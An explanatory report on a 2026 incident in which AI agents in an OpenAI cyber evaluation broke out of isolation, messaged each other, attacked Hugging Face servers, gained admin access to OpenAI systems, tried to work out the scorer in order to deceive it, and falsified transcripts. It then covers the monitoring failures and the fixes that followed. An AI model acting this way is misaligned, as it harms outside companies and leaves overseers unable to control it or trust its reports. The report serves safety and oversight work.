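In July 2026, a cyber evaluation caused the kind of harm that evaluations are meant to prevent. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which models try to exploit flaws in real software. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI ran them with fewer safeguards than its public products have. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access.

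OpenAI later invited three outside researchers to examine how the agents had behaved. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Redwood Research, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to exchange messages and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They seem to have been motivated mainly by learning how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked so that they could deceive it, and less by stealing the answers. An unreleased research model was responsible for most of the activity, and the report attributes roughly 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol.

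The benchmark itself contributed, because some of its tasks were unintentionally impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. The agents rarely gave up, and took greater risks as they went on. Their efforts did not improve their scores, so an evaluator who looked only at the results would have seen nothing unusual.

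#### Warnings that did not stop the tests

The signs had been accumulating for two months:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run leaves a message for others |
| Late May | An internal team sees agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert; staff on call decide that the evaluation can continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after agents overload an internal service |
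| 8 July | Cyber evaluations resume on the rebuilt service, and agents soon start exchanging messages again |
| 11 July | Agents gain control of some of Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to begin stopping the evaluation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which summarises OpenAI's technical report, describes the decision of 27 June. The people who handled the incident of 5 July did not know about the earlier messages or did not understand their significance. OpenAI therefore had the relevant observations but no reliable way to bring them to someone who could stop the tests. By the time it began to stop them, its agents had been inside another company's systems for about eight days and had also gained administrator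 access to part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

A simple interim test of propensity might have given an earlier warning. OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model and found that the agents' unauthorised communication and probing of their surroundings had become more common as training progressed. In some cases the training had rewarded this behaviour. A provider could use an automated monitor to measure how often it occurs at every snapshot. OpenAI already had monitors that read models' reasoning, but did not run them on these evaluations. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate benefits from hindsight, because staff had improved the monitor using what they learned from the incident.

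#### What OpenAI altered

OpenAI isolated the research model's weights, delayed its largest training runs and built more tightly sealed test environments. It now requires monitoring of models' reasoning in every evaluation that uses tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company is also training models to stop when a task is broken. It later introduced the separate protections for research, staff use and release described above.

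In a test that OpenAI designed afterwards, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's usual software and system prompt. But evaluators often have to remove such safeguards to measure what a model can do. Even a quick capability test of a strong model therefore needs secure containment and someone with authority to stop it, which adds to the test's cost.

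The incident also weakens transcripts as evidence. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications by agents in roughly 7% of the transcripts they examined. The agents made them because they believed the scorer would read the transcripts. The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises, relied heavily on AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, and did not check OpenAI's account of earlier events.

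They also acknowledge that a harsh report could discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. This concern influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. The same pressure affects the whole public record. OpenAI was unusually open here, but Hugging Face had already disclosed the intrusion. Axios notes that in the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta said their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release testing. Those cases might have taken longer to become public without the first disclosure.

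### Catches and misses by type of change

The table covers only published cases, so the share of misses in it does not estimate how often interim tests fail.

| Type of change | Case | Test that would show it | Did it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New training snapshot | Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Refusal and scheming tests repeated on each snapshot | Yes, before release |
| First use by staff | Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Alignment review before access | In part; the model passed, and rare reckless acts appeared later |
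| Longer independent work | OpenAI's long-running model, 2026 | Long tasks, judged as a whole | No such test; monitored staff use revealed the failures |
| Update to personality | GPT-4o, April 2025 | Sycophancy test on the combined update | No such test; some testers sensed a problem, but OpenAI launched |
| New model in chat | GPT-5.1, 2025 | Replay of past conversations | Not before release; a later replay detected the fault |
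| New model for coding | GPT-5.5, 2026 | Replay of staff coding sessions | Yes, before release |
| System prompt | Grok, July 2025 | Hostile threads sent through the finished product | No; staff saw the public replies |
| Serving software | Claude, August–September 2025 | Continuous comparison of live servers | No such test; user reports led to the discovery |
| Jump in capability | Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Unsaturated hacking tasks on each snapshot | Found before release, but probably not foreseen |
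| Training that rewards workarounds | OpenAI's research model, 2026 | Rate of unauthorised actions at each snapshot | Not at the time; a later review found the rise |
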